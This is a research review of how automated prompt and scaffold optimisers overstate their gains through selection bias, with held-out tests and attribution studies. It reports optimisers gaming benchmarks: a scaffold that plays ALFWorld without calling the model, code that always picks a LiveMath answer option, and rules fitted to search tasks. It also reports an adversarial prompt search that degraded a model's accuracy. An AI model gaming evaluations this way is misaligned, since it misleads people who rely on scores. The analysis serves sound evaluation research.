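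Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced GEPA, which writes new prompts throughout the search. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, it had 150 training questions and 300 validation questions.

1. Score the starting prompt on all 300 validation questions.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool to improve. Prompts that do best on many individual validation questions are more likely to be picked, so a prompt with a mediocre average can survive if it solves questions that others fail.
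3. Run it on three training questions, and record the model's reasoning, its searches and which documents it missed.
4. Have a language model read these records and rewrite the prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same three questions, and drop it if it does no better.
6. Otherwise, score it on all 300 validation questions and add it to the pool.
7. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the highest average validation score.

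A rejected prompt uses 6 runs and an accepted one 306. The budget of about 6,900 runs therefore limited additions to the pool to at most 21 prompts, and most of the runs were used for validation.

GEPA tells the rewriting model to include niche facts about the task. One finished HotpotQA prompt gives "Madeira archipelago population in 2011" as an example of a good search, which probably came from a training question. This does no harm if the final score comes from other questions, and Agrawal and colleagues used separate test sets. With GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, GEPA raised the average test score on six benchmarks from 53.0% to 65.2%. But with a smaller model, a version of GEPA that merges prompts scored 28.2% on a test of following instructions, compared with 36.9% for the untuned prompt. That test deliberately used kinds of instruction absent from the training and validation tasks.

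### How much the wording matters

Choosing between prompts can inflate a score only if the prompts get different results. Yang and colleagues found that similar wordings can get very different results. With Google's PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% on GSM8K, "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, and a sentence combining the two scored 49.4%. PaLM 2-L had not been trained to follow instructions, and its scores ranged from 34% to 72% across four simple baselines, including an empty prompt. A second Google model that had been trained to follow instructions ranged only from 57% to 66%, although its prompt also put the instruction in a different place.

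Newer models can still be sensitive to changes in the prompt. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions that lower a score. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a mathematics exam from 76% to 10%. In most answers the model had copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in, so the drop is weak evidence about its mathematical ability. A search for the worst case also doesn't show how much scores vary across ordinary rewordings.

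Hu and Tang provide better evidence on ordinary rewordings. They had language models rewrite instructions and scored each rewrite on 600 held-out tasks. The standard deviation of the rewrites' true accuracy ranged from 0.6 to 9.5 points and depended heavily on the task. For one recent model, Qwen3.5-4B, it was 7.0 points for sorting questions by the type of answer they need and 0.9 points for sorting messages from bank customers.

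A wide spread in true quality reduces selection bias. Suppose four rewrites are scored on 16 tasks, and any two get different results on 20% of the tasks. By Hu and Tang's formula, the winner's score will be about 8 points too high if the true spread is 0.6 points, and about 5 points too high if it is 9.5 points.

In footnotes to *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful*, two of Silver's colleagues suggest using rewordings to guard against a phrase that scores well by luck. One would have a language model paraphrase the final prompt, and would report the paraphrases' scores too. The other would choose prompts that do well across small changes of wording. But if the tasks happen to suit every wording, the paraphrases will also score too high.

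### A loop that keeps every improvement

The most detailed measurements of optimism in prompt tuning come from Hu and Tang. Their main study tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and the two sorting tasks just mentioned, TREC and Banking77. Each run started from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model received its current instruction and four failures, and wrote up to four rewrites. The best rewrite replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a fixed set of selection tasks.

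The failures came from a separate pool, so the number of selection tasks affected only how precisely the loop could compare instructions. Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before the first run and repeated each setting eight times. The table shows average results in percentage points.

| Model and benchmark | Selection tasks | Held-out gain | Optimism of the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 16 | 13.7 | 17.3 |
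| 1.5B, TREC | 256 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 16 | 14.0 | 16.6 |
| 7B, TREC | 256 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 16 | −0.6 | 13.2 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 256 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 16 | 1.5 | 19.6 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 256 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection tasks and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, the loop with 16 tasks appeared to improve by 12.5 points while its held-out accuracy fell slightly. The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC, but there was no detectable improvement on GSM8K.

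One reason is that most rewrites made things worse. In separate runs where Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on held-out tasks, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites made after the first round improved on the current instruction. Having a 14-billion-parameter model write them did not change this share much. The better an instruction already is, the more of the apparent progress is luck. When Qwen3.5-4B started from a good instruction, the loop with 16 tasks produced apparent gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the held-out changes were −1.5 and +0.2.

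The selection formula predicted the size of the error well on average, but only in the first round. With 16 tasks, rewrites accepted in that round looked 9.1 points better than they were, and the formula predicted 9.0. In individual settings the prediction was off by up to 6 points.

### Lock-in and stricter acceptance rules

After the first round, the current instruction is harder to beat because luck raised its score, an effect Hu and Tang call lock-in. With 16 tasks, the measured gains from instructions accepted in later rounds were too high by 5.2 points on average, about half the error the formula predicts for fresh tasks. The total error still grew, from 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 in the last ten.

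Lock-in could also cause a loop to reject real improvements, but the evidence for this is weak. In the second half of the runs that scored every rewrite, only 2.3% of rewrites beat the current instruction by more than 1.8 points, roughly the smallest difference that 600 held-out tasks can detect, so the loop had mostly run out of clearly better rewrites. Drawing new selection tasks each round prevents lock-in, but in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it, the loop accepted twice as many rewrites and ended with a smaller held-out gain, 14.4 points instead of 21.3. They compared only three runs of each method.

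Hu and Tang also tested stricter rules for accepting a rewrite. The first was a significance test at the 5% level, under which a rewrite that loses no tasks must gain at least five. With 16 selection tasks, this rule accepted only two rewrites in eight runs of the smaller model on TREC, compared with 22 under the ordinary rule, and it more than halved the held-out gain. The second rule chose a rewrite on half the tasks and confirmed it on the other half. The third set its threshold using the effects of rewrites in earlier runs. With 16 tasks, the second and third rules ended 1.6 and 2.1 points below the ordinary rule on average, though both differences could be due to chance. The third rule had worked better when they tested single decisions on fresh tasks, but that advantage disappeared over whole runs.

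Measuring the gain on separate tasks worked much better. Across 151 runs with 16 selection tasks, the loop's own estimate of its gain was 10.8 points too high on average. Scoring only the first and last instructions on 64 unused tasks removed this bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This added 128 task attempts to each run, a tenth of the number the loop had already used. But that error is still about as large as the average true gain in those runs. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred tasks.

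### Why more validation tasks helped MIPROv2 but not GEPA

Hu and Tang found the same kind of upward bias in the validation scores of GEPA and MIPROv2. Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks, and a 27-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts. The table shows the gain over the starting prompt in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

| Optimiser | Benchmark | Validation tasks | Gain on validation tasks | Held-out gain |
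|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA | TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2 | TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2 | TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2 | Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2 | Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

On TREC, the larger set doubled MIPROv2's held-out gain but made no detectable difference to GEPA's. This is probably due to the budget rather than the optimisers. MIPROv2 ran 24 trials with either set, on almost the same proposed instructions. The larger set let it compare the same candidates more precisely, but took 6,144 task runs instead of 384. With only 16 tasks, several candidates often tied for first place and MIPROv2 kept the earliest, which was the original prompt in three of the ten optimisation runs.

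GEPA had a fixed budget of 2,250 runs. It built a pool of 91 prompts with 16 validation tasks, but only 9 with 256 tasks. With the smaller set, GEPA distinguished good prompts from bad ones less reliably but had about ten times as many to choose from, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

### More tasks or more candidates

The selection formula shows why they might cancel. Suppose a developer can do 1,600 runs, the prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, and any two prompts get different results on 20% of tasks. The table shows the winner's expected lead over the average prompt, in percentage points.

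| Tasks per prompt | Prompts tried | Apparent lead | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100 | 23.5 | 6.7 |
| 64 | 25 | 12.5 | 7.7 |
| 256 | 6 | 6.8 | 5.9 |

The real lead changes by less than 2 points, while the apparent lead more than triples. A developer who only wants a good prompt can therefore use a small validation set with little loss, as long as they try correspondingly more prompts. But the winning score is then almost useless as an estimate of capability. If the prompts barely differ in quality, it is better to use more tasks and fewer prompts. With a true standard deviation of 1 point, 256 tasks would give the largest real lead, but that lead would be only about half a point.

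The calculation assumes that all prompts come from the same distribution. GEPA's later prompts build on its earlier ones, so extra rounds may improve its prompts more than the table suggests.

### Larger models and longer tasks

Hu and Tang's experiments used short tasks that did not require tools or writing software, and the models doing the tasks were fairly small, with at most 7 billion parameters. It is hard to tell how the results would change with a frontier model. Google's instruction-trained model was less sensitive to wording than the one without that training, which suggests that lucky prompts would raise its scores less. But Perez and colleagues found that prompt selection became less reliable as models grew, although their largest model dates from 2020.

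Results probably vary more between reruns on long agent tasks. When Hu and Tang scored the same starting instruction in different runs, up to 9.8% of results changed on GSM8K, where the model writes out its working, but at most 1.5% changed on the sorting tasks. An agent that takes hundreds of steps has many more chances to diverge from its previous run. Each run also takes longer and costs more, so developers tend to have fewer tasks and fewer repeats to average over.

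The main study also omits part of how people tune scaffolds, because the rewriting model was never shown failures from the selection tasks. Hu and Tang did show it those failures in earlier, exploratory runs. With 16 tasks, optimism in the later rounds was 16.5 points in those runs and 13.6 in the main study, after subtracting the effect of chance on the starting instruction's score. That difference is within the margin of error, and the two sets of runs did not cover the same settings. The rewrites were also limited to 180 words, which leaves little room for advice about particular tasks. A scaffold can contain thousands of lines of code, so access to the failures could matter much more there.

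## Experiments: do tuned scaffolds work on new tasks?

Prompt optimisers rewrite a few sentences, but in 2026 several groups published programs that rewrite the whole scaffold, including its tools and control code. Some of these groups reported gains on the same tasks that had guided the rewriting. Other researchers have since tested the rewritten scaffolds on held-out tasks and found gains ranging from zero to more than 20 points.

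### How automatic scaffold search works

In automatic scaffold search, one model attempts the tasks inside the scaffold, and another, the optimiser, tunes the scaffold in place of a developer. The optimiser reads the scaffold's code, the scores and the transcripts, edits the scaffold, and runs the new version on the same search tasks. After a set number of rounds, the search keeps the version with the highest score.

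Meta-Harness, from March 2026, and Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), from April, differ mainly in how the optimiser reads the transcripts. Meta-Harness gives an ordinary coding agent the raw transcripts and a short instruction file. AHE has a separate debugging agent that searches the transcripts, writes a report on each task and summarises the reports for the editing agent. AHE also has an agent that searches outside the benchmark for scaffolds that people have already tuned to that benchmark.

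On Terminal-Bench, AHE usually began by adding advice to the prompt, such as copying fragile files before changing them. When advice stopped helping, AHE wrote code that warned the model about its remaining turns or prevented the model from finishing while required files were missing. Most of these changes sound useful on any command-line task.

*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that AHE was evaluated on the same tasks used for its search, and that Meta-Harness had separate test sets in several domains but not for Terminal-Bench. The original evaluations therefore could not show whether scaffolds tuned on these tasks would also work on new ones.

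### A held-out test with no average gain

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AHE on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and started from a scaffold whose only tool was the command line. They switched off AHE's agent for finding outside scaffolds, so any gain had to come from the search itself.

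The first experiment compared AHE with simpler ways to use the same number of attempts, five per task. Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one. Sequential refinement shows the model a summary of its last attempt before it tries again. A fourth method, called harness scaling, rewrites the scaffold separately for each task. The table shows average scores over the three models, in percent. The methods in the last two columns could also use the benchmark's own tests as feedback.

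| Method | Without tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| AHE | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Parallel sampling has the same score in both of the last columns because the tests identify any successful attempt. The pass@5 column is therefore the fairer comparison, and in it AHE scores 3 points below parallel sampling and 8 below sequential refinement. The budget includes only attempts at tasks, so it does not count AHE's editing.

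For the held-out test, Wang, Zhu and colleagues split the benchmark into 45 search tasks, 10 validation tasks and 34 held-out tasks. They used AHE to tune a scaffold on the search tasks and chose the version that did best on the validation tasks. On the held-out tasks, Opus 4.6 went from 63.3% to 64.5%, GPT-5.4 stayed at 72.1%, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 54.4% to 53.0%. The average was 63.2% before and after tuning. With twice as many rounds, Opus 4.6 scored 63.0%.

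### How large a gain 34 tasks could miss

Wang, Zhu and colleagues averaged two runs and gave no error bars, but their other results are enough to estimate the noise between runs. The starting scaffold solved 68% of tasks in a single attempt and 82% in at least one of five. If success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1), two runs of the same scaffold will have different outcomes on about 15% of tasks. With two runs on 34 tasks, the difference between two equally good scaffolds has a standard error of √(0.15/68), or 4.7 points, for one model and 2.7 points for the average of three models. The average gain on these particular tasks could therefore be anywhere from about −5 to +5 points.

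The choice of those 34 tasks adds uncertainty. Suppose tuning permanently changes the result on 9% of tasks, some for the better and some for the worse. That is within the range Hu and Tang saw when they rewrote prompts. The 95% margin then grows to about 8 points if the three models' scaffolds affect different tasks, and 11 if they affect the same ones. Even with the 8-point margin, the true gain would have to be about 11 points for this test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

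A modest gain is therefore still possible. The evidence for overfitting is also weaker than Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest when they write of "severe overfitting". When AHE searched and reported results on the same 89 tasks, its single-attempt score rose by only 2.1 points, which is well within the noise, so there was little gain that overfitting could have produced.

### A new scaffold for every game

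The same researchers got much better results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games in which the agent has to discover the rules and the goal. The score rewards completing levels in few actions compared with people. Wang, Zhu and colleagues let the agent write its own notes, tools and instructions while it played, and compared this with sequential refinement under a fixed scaffold. Both methods had a limit of 2,000 actions. Over 25 games, the score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Terra. With Opus, 19 games improved and four got worse, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

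In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading the symbols on the screen. With notes alone, it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it made one that compared symbols pixel by pixel, and it cleared all six levels in 256 actions.

On five longer games from EdgeBench, a benchmark of long-running agent tasks, the average score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. This is weaker evidence because three of the ten scores fell.

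Each scaffold was intentionally built for the game on which it was scored. The scores fairly measure what an agent can do when it may build tools as it works and gets its feedback from the game itself, but they don't show whether a scaffold built for one game would help with another.

### Gains on new software tasks

VERSE is an addition to existing optimisers that lets them test a draft edit on up to three search tasks before submitting it. A task counts as fixed only if it passes twice. Between rounds, the optimiser can also rewrite its own instructions and tools. Wang, Ge and colleagues evaluated VERSE on SWE-rebench, a collection of real software problems from GitHub that grows every month. They used 110 search tasks and 50 validation tasks from releases up to February 2026, and 108 held-out tasks from the March release. They later added 107 held-out tasks from the July release. All the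 earlier tasks were in Python, but 87 of the July tasks were in other languages.

They rebuilt four published optimisers under common rules and ran each with and without VERSE. Qwen3.8-27B did the tasks, and with the untuned scaffold it solved 34.0% of the March tasks and 27.4% of the July tasks. The table shows the change from those scores, in points, for the version chosen on validation.

| Optimiser | Alone, March | Alone, July | With VERSE, March | With VERSE, July |
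|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +5.2 | +1.2 | +8.3 | +10.3 |
| AHE | 0.0 | −1.2 | +1.2 | +2.8 |
| Self-Harness | −4.3 | +1.9 | +0.9 | +2.8 |
| HarnessX | −1.2 | 0.0 | +1.9 | +10.3 |
| Average | −0.1 | +0.5 | +3.1 | +6.5 |

On average, the four optimisers gained nothing without VERSE, much like AHE on Terminal-Bench. With VERSE, they gained on both test sets. Each row comes from one search per method, so the small differences mean little. HarnessX's −1.2 is noise, because the untuned scaffold was selected in validation and the researchers scored it again.

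Wang, Ge and colleagues repeated some searches three times with a smaller commercial model. VERSE, added to HarnessX, gained 4.1 points on average on SWE-rebench and 3.5 on Terminal-Bench, while AHE gained 1.2 and 0.4. The Terminal-Bench experiment is a partial replication of the earlier null result with more data. It used 104 search tasks from older versions of the benchmark and 50 validation tasks, and held out all 89 tasks of the current generation.

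The logs help explain why gains are hard to get. With each edit, the optimiser listed the failing search tasks it predicted the edit would fix, and only one in ten of those passed in the next run. Over 18 searches, the edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134, counting only changes that recurred on a rerun.

*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from another new optimiser. The optimiser diagnoses failures on a small batch of search tasks, edits the scaffold and reruns the batch. If the batch score improves, it tests the edit on the validation tasks. It also keeps a history of its edits and their effects so it can combine parts of earlier versions. Claude Opus 4.6 was both the optimiser and the model doing the tasks.

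On two of the three benchmarks, the held-out tasks came from different groups than the search tasks. GAIA2 simulates the phones of several fictional people. The search used 75 tasks from one person's phone, and validation used 65 from another's. The score on 300 held-out tasks from three other people's phones rose from 53.0% to 62.0%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, the search used 79 tasks from one project and validation used 80 from two others. The score on 237 held-out tasks from three new projects rose from 37.3% to 46.9%.

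Each main result came from one search. For GAIA2, Park and colleagues repeated the search once with the same data and once with another person's phone, and tested the results on 112 of the held-out tasks. The gains from the three searches were 9.2, 7.1 and 5.9 points, so the improvement was probably not due to a single lucky search.

The third benchmark was Terminal-Bench 2.0, randomly split into 30, 19 and 40 tasks. The score rose from 40% to 50%, a net gain of four tasks. If only those four changed, the chance that all would go the same way by luck is one in eight. The size of the gain also depends on which version is counted. Park and colleagues list one from the second iteration, which scored 45%, and one from the 34th, which scored 50%, and they use the later one for their headline result. But they also report that validation accuracy peaked after 31 task attempts, which suggests that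 validation favoured the earlier version. If so, the gain under their own selection rule was 5 points.

### Savings that transfer

In *SoL-Pi*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched for scaffold changes that save tokens without much loss of ability. They searched on 535 tasks, 495 from GitHub and 40 synthetic. They kept EdgeBench out of the search, using 11 of its 51 public tasks to accept or reject finished scaffolds and reserving the other 40 for the final test. The published averages cover all 51 tasks, including the 11 used to accept or reject scaffolds.

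Four changes remained. One lets the agent edit a file and test it in a single step. Another replaces long tool outputs with a short excerpt after two requests. A third shortens test logs, and the fourth compresses the conversation when the benefit justifies it.

The search used only GPT-5.6 Sol. Together, the four changes cut the cost of EdgeBench by 33% with that model and by almost the same amount with Opus 5. But the score fell from 44.8 to 42.0 with GPT-5.6 Sol and from 44.8 to 42.2 with Opus 5. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, the agent solved 15 instead of 18, at 26% lower cost. Liu and colleagues give no error bars, and drops this small could be due to chance. The savings clearly transferred, but these results show no gain in ability.

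They also report a "performance" version that beats the original scaffold by 2.4 points with GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.7 with Opus 5. They tested each change alone and, for each model, kept the one with the highest EdgeBench score, so the benchmark was no longer held out. A rough correction is to choose the change using one model and score it with the other. This reduces the gains to 1.8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.3 for Opus 5. These figures could still be too high, because both models were scored on the same tasks and a change that happens to suit those tasks could help both.

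### Validation scores during the search

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) compares models by how well they improve a scaffold. The model acting as optimiser can read the development tasks and the transcripts of attempts at them, but it gets only an average score for the validation tasks. The held-out tasks stay on a separate server until it names its final version. The starting scaffolds are deliberately basic, and the optimiser may make up to four full passes through each visible set.

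Some of the held-out gains were very large. The table shows scores for Opus 5 working in a coding tool that all the models used, averaged over two searches and calculated from the published gains. The last column shows the largest difference that Ursekar and colleagues treat as noise, based on scoring the same scaffold twice.

| Benchmark | Starting scaffold | After search | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
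| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 34% | 76% | ±3 points |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed collection) | 46% | 72% | ±4 points |
| Terminal-Bench | 24% | 46% | ±4 points |

GPT-5.6 Terra, the weakest optimiser, made no clear difference on BrowseComp-Plus or Terminal-Bench.

In most of the searches, the best validation score was higher than the final version's held-out score. Ursekar and colleagues point out that the validation tasks may be easier, so they don't attribute the gap to overfitting alone. Selection bias should raise the best validation score even with so few passes, by about one standard error when choosing among four equally good versions.

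For AutoSaddler's Terminal-Bench search, the starting scaffold's score on each set is known, so the gains can be compared even if the sets differ in difficulty. The score rose 21 points on the validation tasks, from 52.6% to 73.7%, but at most 10 points on the held-out tasks. Much of that difference could be chance, because there were only 19 validation tasks.

Separate validation tasks still improved the result. When Park and colleagues removed the validation check from AutoSaddler and repeated the search, the score on 112 held-out GAIA2 tasks was 50.0%, compared with 60.7% for the full method and 51.5% for the untuned scaffold. In a related run, which also dropped the review of past edits, the optimiser added a tool for progress messages and forced the agent to use it instead of the normal message tool. The scores on the search tasks did not prevent this edit, but the failure rate on validation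 tasks that the original scaffold had passed rose from 8% to 22%.

### Why the results differ

The next table compares the main held-out results. The margins are based on run-to-run variation and the earlier assumption that tuning permanently changes the result on 9% of tasks. They leave out most of the variation between searches, so the true uncertainty is larger.

| Optimiser and benchmark | Search / validation / held-out tasks | Untuned score | Held-out gain in points |
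|---|---|---|---|
| AHE, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 45 / 10 / 34 | 63% | 0 ± 8 |
| VERSE with Meta-Harness, SWE-rebench (March) | 110 / 50 / 108 | 34% | 8 ± 6 |
| VERSE with Meta-Harness, SWE-rebench (July) | 110 / 50 / 107 | 27% | 10 ± 7 |
| VERSE with HarnessX, Terminal-Bench, three searches | 104 / 50 / 89 | 37% | 3 ± 7 |
| AutoSaddler, GAIA2 | 75 / 65 / 300 | 53% | 9 ± 4 |
| AutoSaddler, SWE-Bench Pro | 79 / 80 / 237 | 37% | 10 ± 7 |
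| AutoSaddler, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 30 / 19 / 40 | 40% | 10 ± 9 |
| SoL-Pi (all four changes), EdgeBench | 535 / 11 / 40 | 45 | −3, no error bars |

Part of the disagreement may be noise. AHE and AutoSaddler differ by 10 points on Terminal-Bench, but the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points.

The studies also agree more about the older optimisers than their headline results suggest. AHE gained close to nothing in both papers that tested it on held-out tasks. In Park and colleagues' tests, Meta-Harness gained 0.2 points on GAIA2, lost 2.0 on SWE-Bench Pro and gained 3.3 on Terminal-Bench. Only VERSE and AutoSaddler gained consistently, and in both cases the system's developers ran the comparison. They know their own method best and had to adapt or rebuild the competing ones, which could make the competitors look worse than they are.

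A scaffold that scores poorly at the start leaves more failures that a better one could fix. This probably explains most of the large gains in HarnessOpt-Bench, where the Terminal-Bench agent began at 24%. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also started from a very simple scaffold, but their models already solved most tasks with it, and they suspect many of the remaining failures come from the models themselves.

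AutoSaddler began with established scaffolds, but they may not have suited the model. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.6 scored 40% with AutoSaddler's starting scaffold and 50% after tuning. The same model scored 70% with only a command line in Wang, Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different benchmark versions, tasks and model settings, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a gap that large suggests that some of AutoSaddler's gain may have come from fixing a poor setup. Tuning doesn't always help when there is room for improvement, since AHE also gained nothing on SWE-rebench, where two-thirds of the tasks were still unsolved.

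The number of search tasks doesn't explain much of the difference in gains. AutoSaddler gained up to 10 points from 30 search tasks, while AHE gained nothing from 110. The size of the validation set is a more likely cause. With 10 validation tasks, the difference between two equally good scaffolds has a standard error of about 12 points from rerun noise alone, so Wang, Zhu and colleagues were choosing between AHE's versions almost at random. A larger validation set would have helped only if one of the versions was better.

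The optimisers received different amounts of information about validation results. HarnessOpt-Bench provided only averages. VERSE also listed which validation tasks had changed between pass and fail, without their contents, and AutoSaddler's optimiser had access to how its edits had performed on validation. This information can inflate validation scores, but not gains measured on separate held-out tasks.

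Gains from tuning a scaffold carry over best to tasks like those it was tuned on. AutoSaddler tuned a scaffold on a Python project, and the gain on SWE-Bench Pro was 17.4 points for a new Python project, 5.5 for a Go project and 2.4 for a TypeScript project. VERSE's scaffolds carried over from Python to other languages, but not to a different type of task. When Wang, Ge and colleagues took ten scaffolds tuned on SWE-rebench and ran them on Terminal-Bench without further tuning, all ten scored below the untuned scaffold there.

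AHE's null result is harder to explain this way, because its held-out tasks came from the same benchmark as its search tasks. But that benchmark, Terminal-Bench, ranges from system administration to machine learning, so tuning on 45 of its tasks may help little with the other 34. SWE-rebench tasks all involve reading a project's code, finding a fault and changing the code until the tests pass, so advice that helps with one is more likely to help with another.

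A larger test could separate these explanations. An evaluator would need about 500 held-out tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain with one model, assuming two runs per task and the same noise as before.

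## Experiments: where a tuned scaffold's gain comes from

A held-out test shows whether a tuned scaffold's gain carries over to new tasks, but not what produced the gain. The scaffold may help the model use its tools better, run the model more times per task, or contain a rule that works only on the benchmark it was tuned on. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure how much each of these contributes.

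### Splitting a gain into three parts

The method compares the original and tuned scaffolds with two extra versions.

1. Score the original and tuned scaffolds on the search tasks, and stop if the difference could easily be chance.
2. Give the original scaffold as much computing per task as the tuned one uses, for example by running it ten times and taking a majority vote. This version is the compute-matched baseline.
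3. Have an AI agent look through the tuned scaffold's code, prompts and transcripts for rules that exploit the benchmark. Disable those rules and leave everything else in place.
4. Score both new versions on the same tasks.

A person reviews the compute matching and the choice of rules to disable. The gain then splits into three differences:

- Extra compute is the compute-matched baseline's score minus the original scaffold's.
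- Overfitting is the tuned scaffold's score minus its score with the shortcuts disabled.
- The remainder is the score with the shortcuts disabled minus the compute-matched baseline's.

These add up to the total gain, because the two new scores cancel. Ding and colleagues count a rule as overfitting if it exploits a pattern in how the benchmark was built, even if the held-out tasks share that pattern. Overfitting in their sense can therefore be large even when optimism is close to zero.

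In one case, the Meta-Harness optimiser tuned a scaffold for a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 48 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. The score rose by 27.1 points, or 13 tasks. The tuned scaffold made 1.44 times as many model calls as the original, so Ding and colleagues gave the original three attempts per task instead of two, and it solved three more tasks. The agent also flagged a rule that warned the model whenever a fix added 12 lines or deleted 8, limits the optimiser had taken from successful fixes on the search tasks. With the rule disabled, the tuned scaffold solved three fewer tasks. The remaining seven tasks came from other edits, such as a warning when a command had failed to change any file. Overfitting therefore accounts for 23% of the gain, extra compute for 23%, and the other edits for 54%.

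These counts are small. If a rerun changes the result on 15% of tasks, as estimated earlier for Terminal-Bench, two runs of the same scaffold on 48 tasks would typically differ by a net 2.7 tasks. The three tasks attributed to the line-count rule could easily be due to chance, and the significance test covers only the total gain.

### How the shares vary by benchmark

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and optimiser. The optimisers were Meta-Harness, AHE and SkillOpt. SkillOpt edits only a skill, which is a file of written instructions that the model receives with each task. The gain on the search tasks was statistically significant in 21 of the 25 settings. They attributed an average of 54% of this gain to overfitting and 14% to extra compute. The table shows averages by benchmark, calculated from their results.

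| Benchmark | Settings | Overfitting | Extra compute | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (lists of creative associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |
| All | 21 | 54% | 14% | 32% |

The overall averages reflect the choice of benchmarks as much as the effects of scaffold tuning, because ALFWorld and LiveMath account for 13 of the 21 settings. Weighting the four benchmarks equally would give averages of 44% for overfitting and 22% for extra compute.

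CREATE rewards long lists of good, varied answers, so calling the model more often is an easy way to raise the score. Meta-Harness wrote a scaffold for Claude Haiku 4.5 that made 20 calls per question, and the original scaffold recovered 49% of the gain when given the same compute. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the original scaffold beat the tuned one at equal compute. SkillOpt couldn't add calls, and neither of its CREATE searches produced a significant gain.

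SWE-bench has by far the largest remainder, but the remainder is only an upper limit on real improvement. When the agent finds no shortcut, any luck that helped a version win the search stays in the remainder. In two of the five SWE-bench settings, Ding and colleagues attributed the whole gain (only four and six tasks out of 48) to the remainder, yet the tuned scaffold did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

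The remainder can also include gains from answer format. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B an 18-word instruction to answer reading questions with the shortest suitable piece of text. With a minimal scaffold, the instruction raised the model's score by 66 points. But 96% of its answers without the instruction already contained the right answer, and the scorer marked many of them wrong because it required an exact match. With a scaffold that specified the answer format and reported errors, the same instruction added only 2 points.

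### A scaffold that never calls the model

In ALFWorld, an agent moves through a text simulation of a house and does chores such as heating an object and putting it on a table. Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the optimiser, raised the score of Qwen3.5-0.8B from 0% to 100% on 50 search games. The scaffold grew from 66 lines of code to 503, and the final version never called Qwen. It picked out the objects by matching the wording of the instructions, and it contained a table of likely places for 47 objects and fixed recipes for each chore, such as using the fridge to cool something.

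The program also solved 93.3% of the held-out games, which Ding and colleagues had deliberately made different from the search games. Of the 120 held-out games, 75 belonged to three kinds of chore that were missing from the search games. One of these was cooling an object, yet the program included a procedure for it. Ding and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.8 drew on prior knowledge of this popular benchmark when it wrote the code.

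This scaffold's score is no use as an estimate of what Qwen can do, because Qwen contributed nothing to it. The optimiser wrote a program that plays the game, so the score is better evidence about the optimiser. By the usual measure, though, the scaffold barely overfitted, since its optimism is less than 7 points.

### An answer option that is always right

The LiveMath questions appear to come from *LiveMathematicianBench* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which turns theorems from recent papers into multiple-choice questions. In 21 of the 35 search questions and 53 of the 124 test questions, one option was that another option is true but a stronger result can be proved. That option was the right answer every time.

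All three optimisers found this pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code that searched for the option's wording and selected that option without calling the model. SkillOpt made it the default answer in its written instructions, and AHE instructed the model to choose it whenever a stronger true statement existed.

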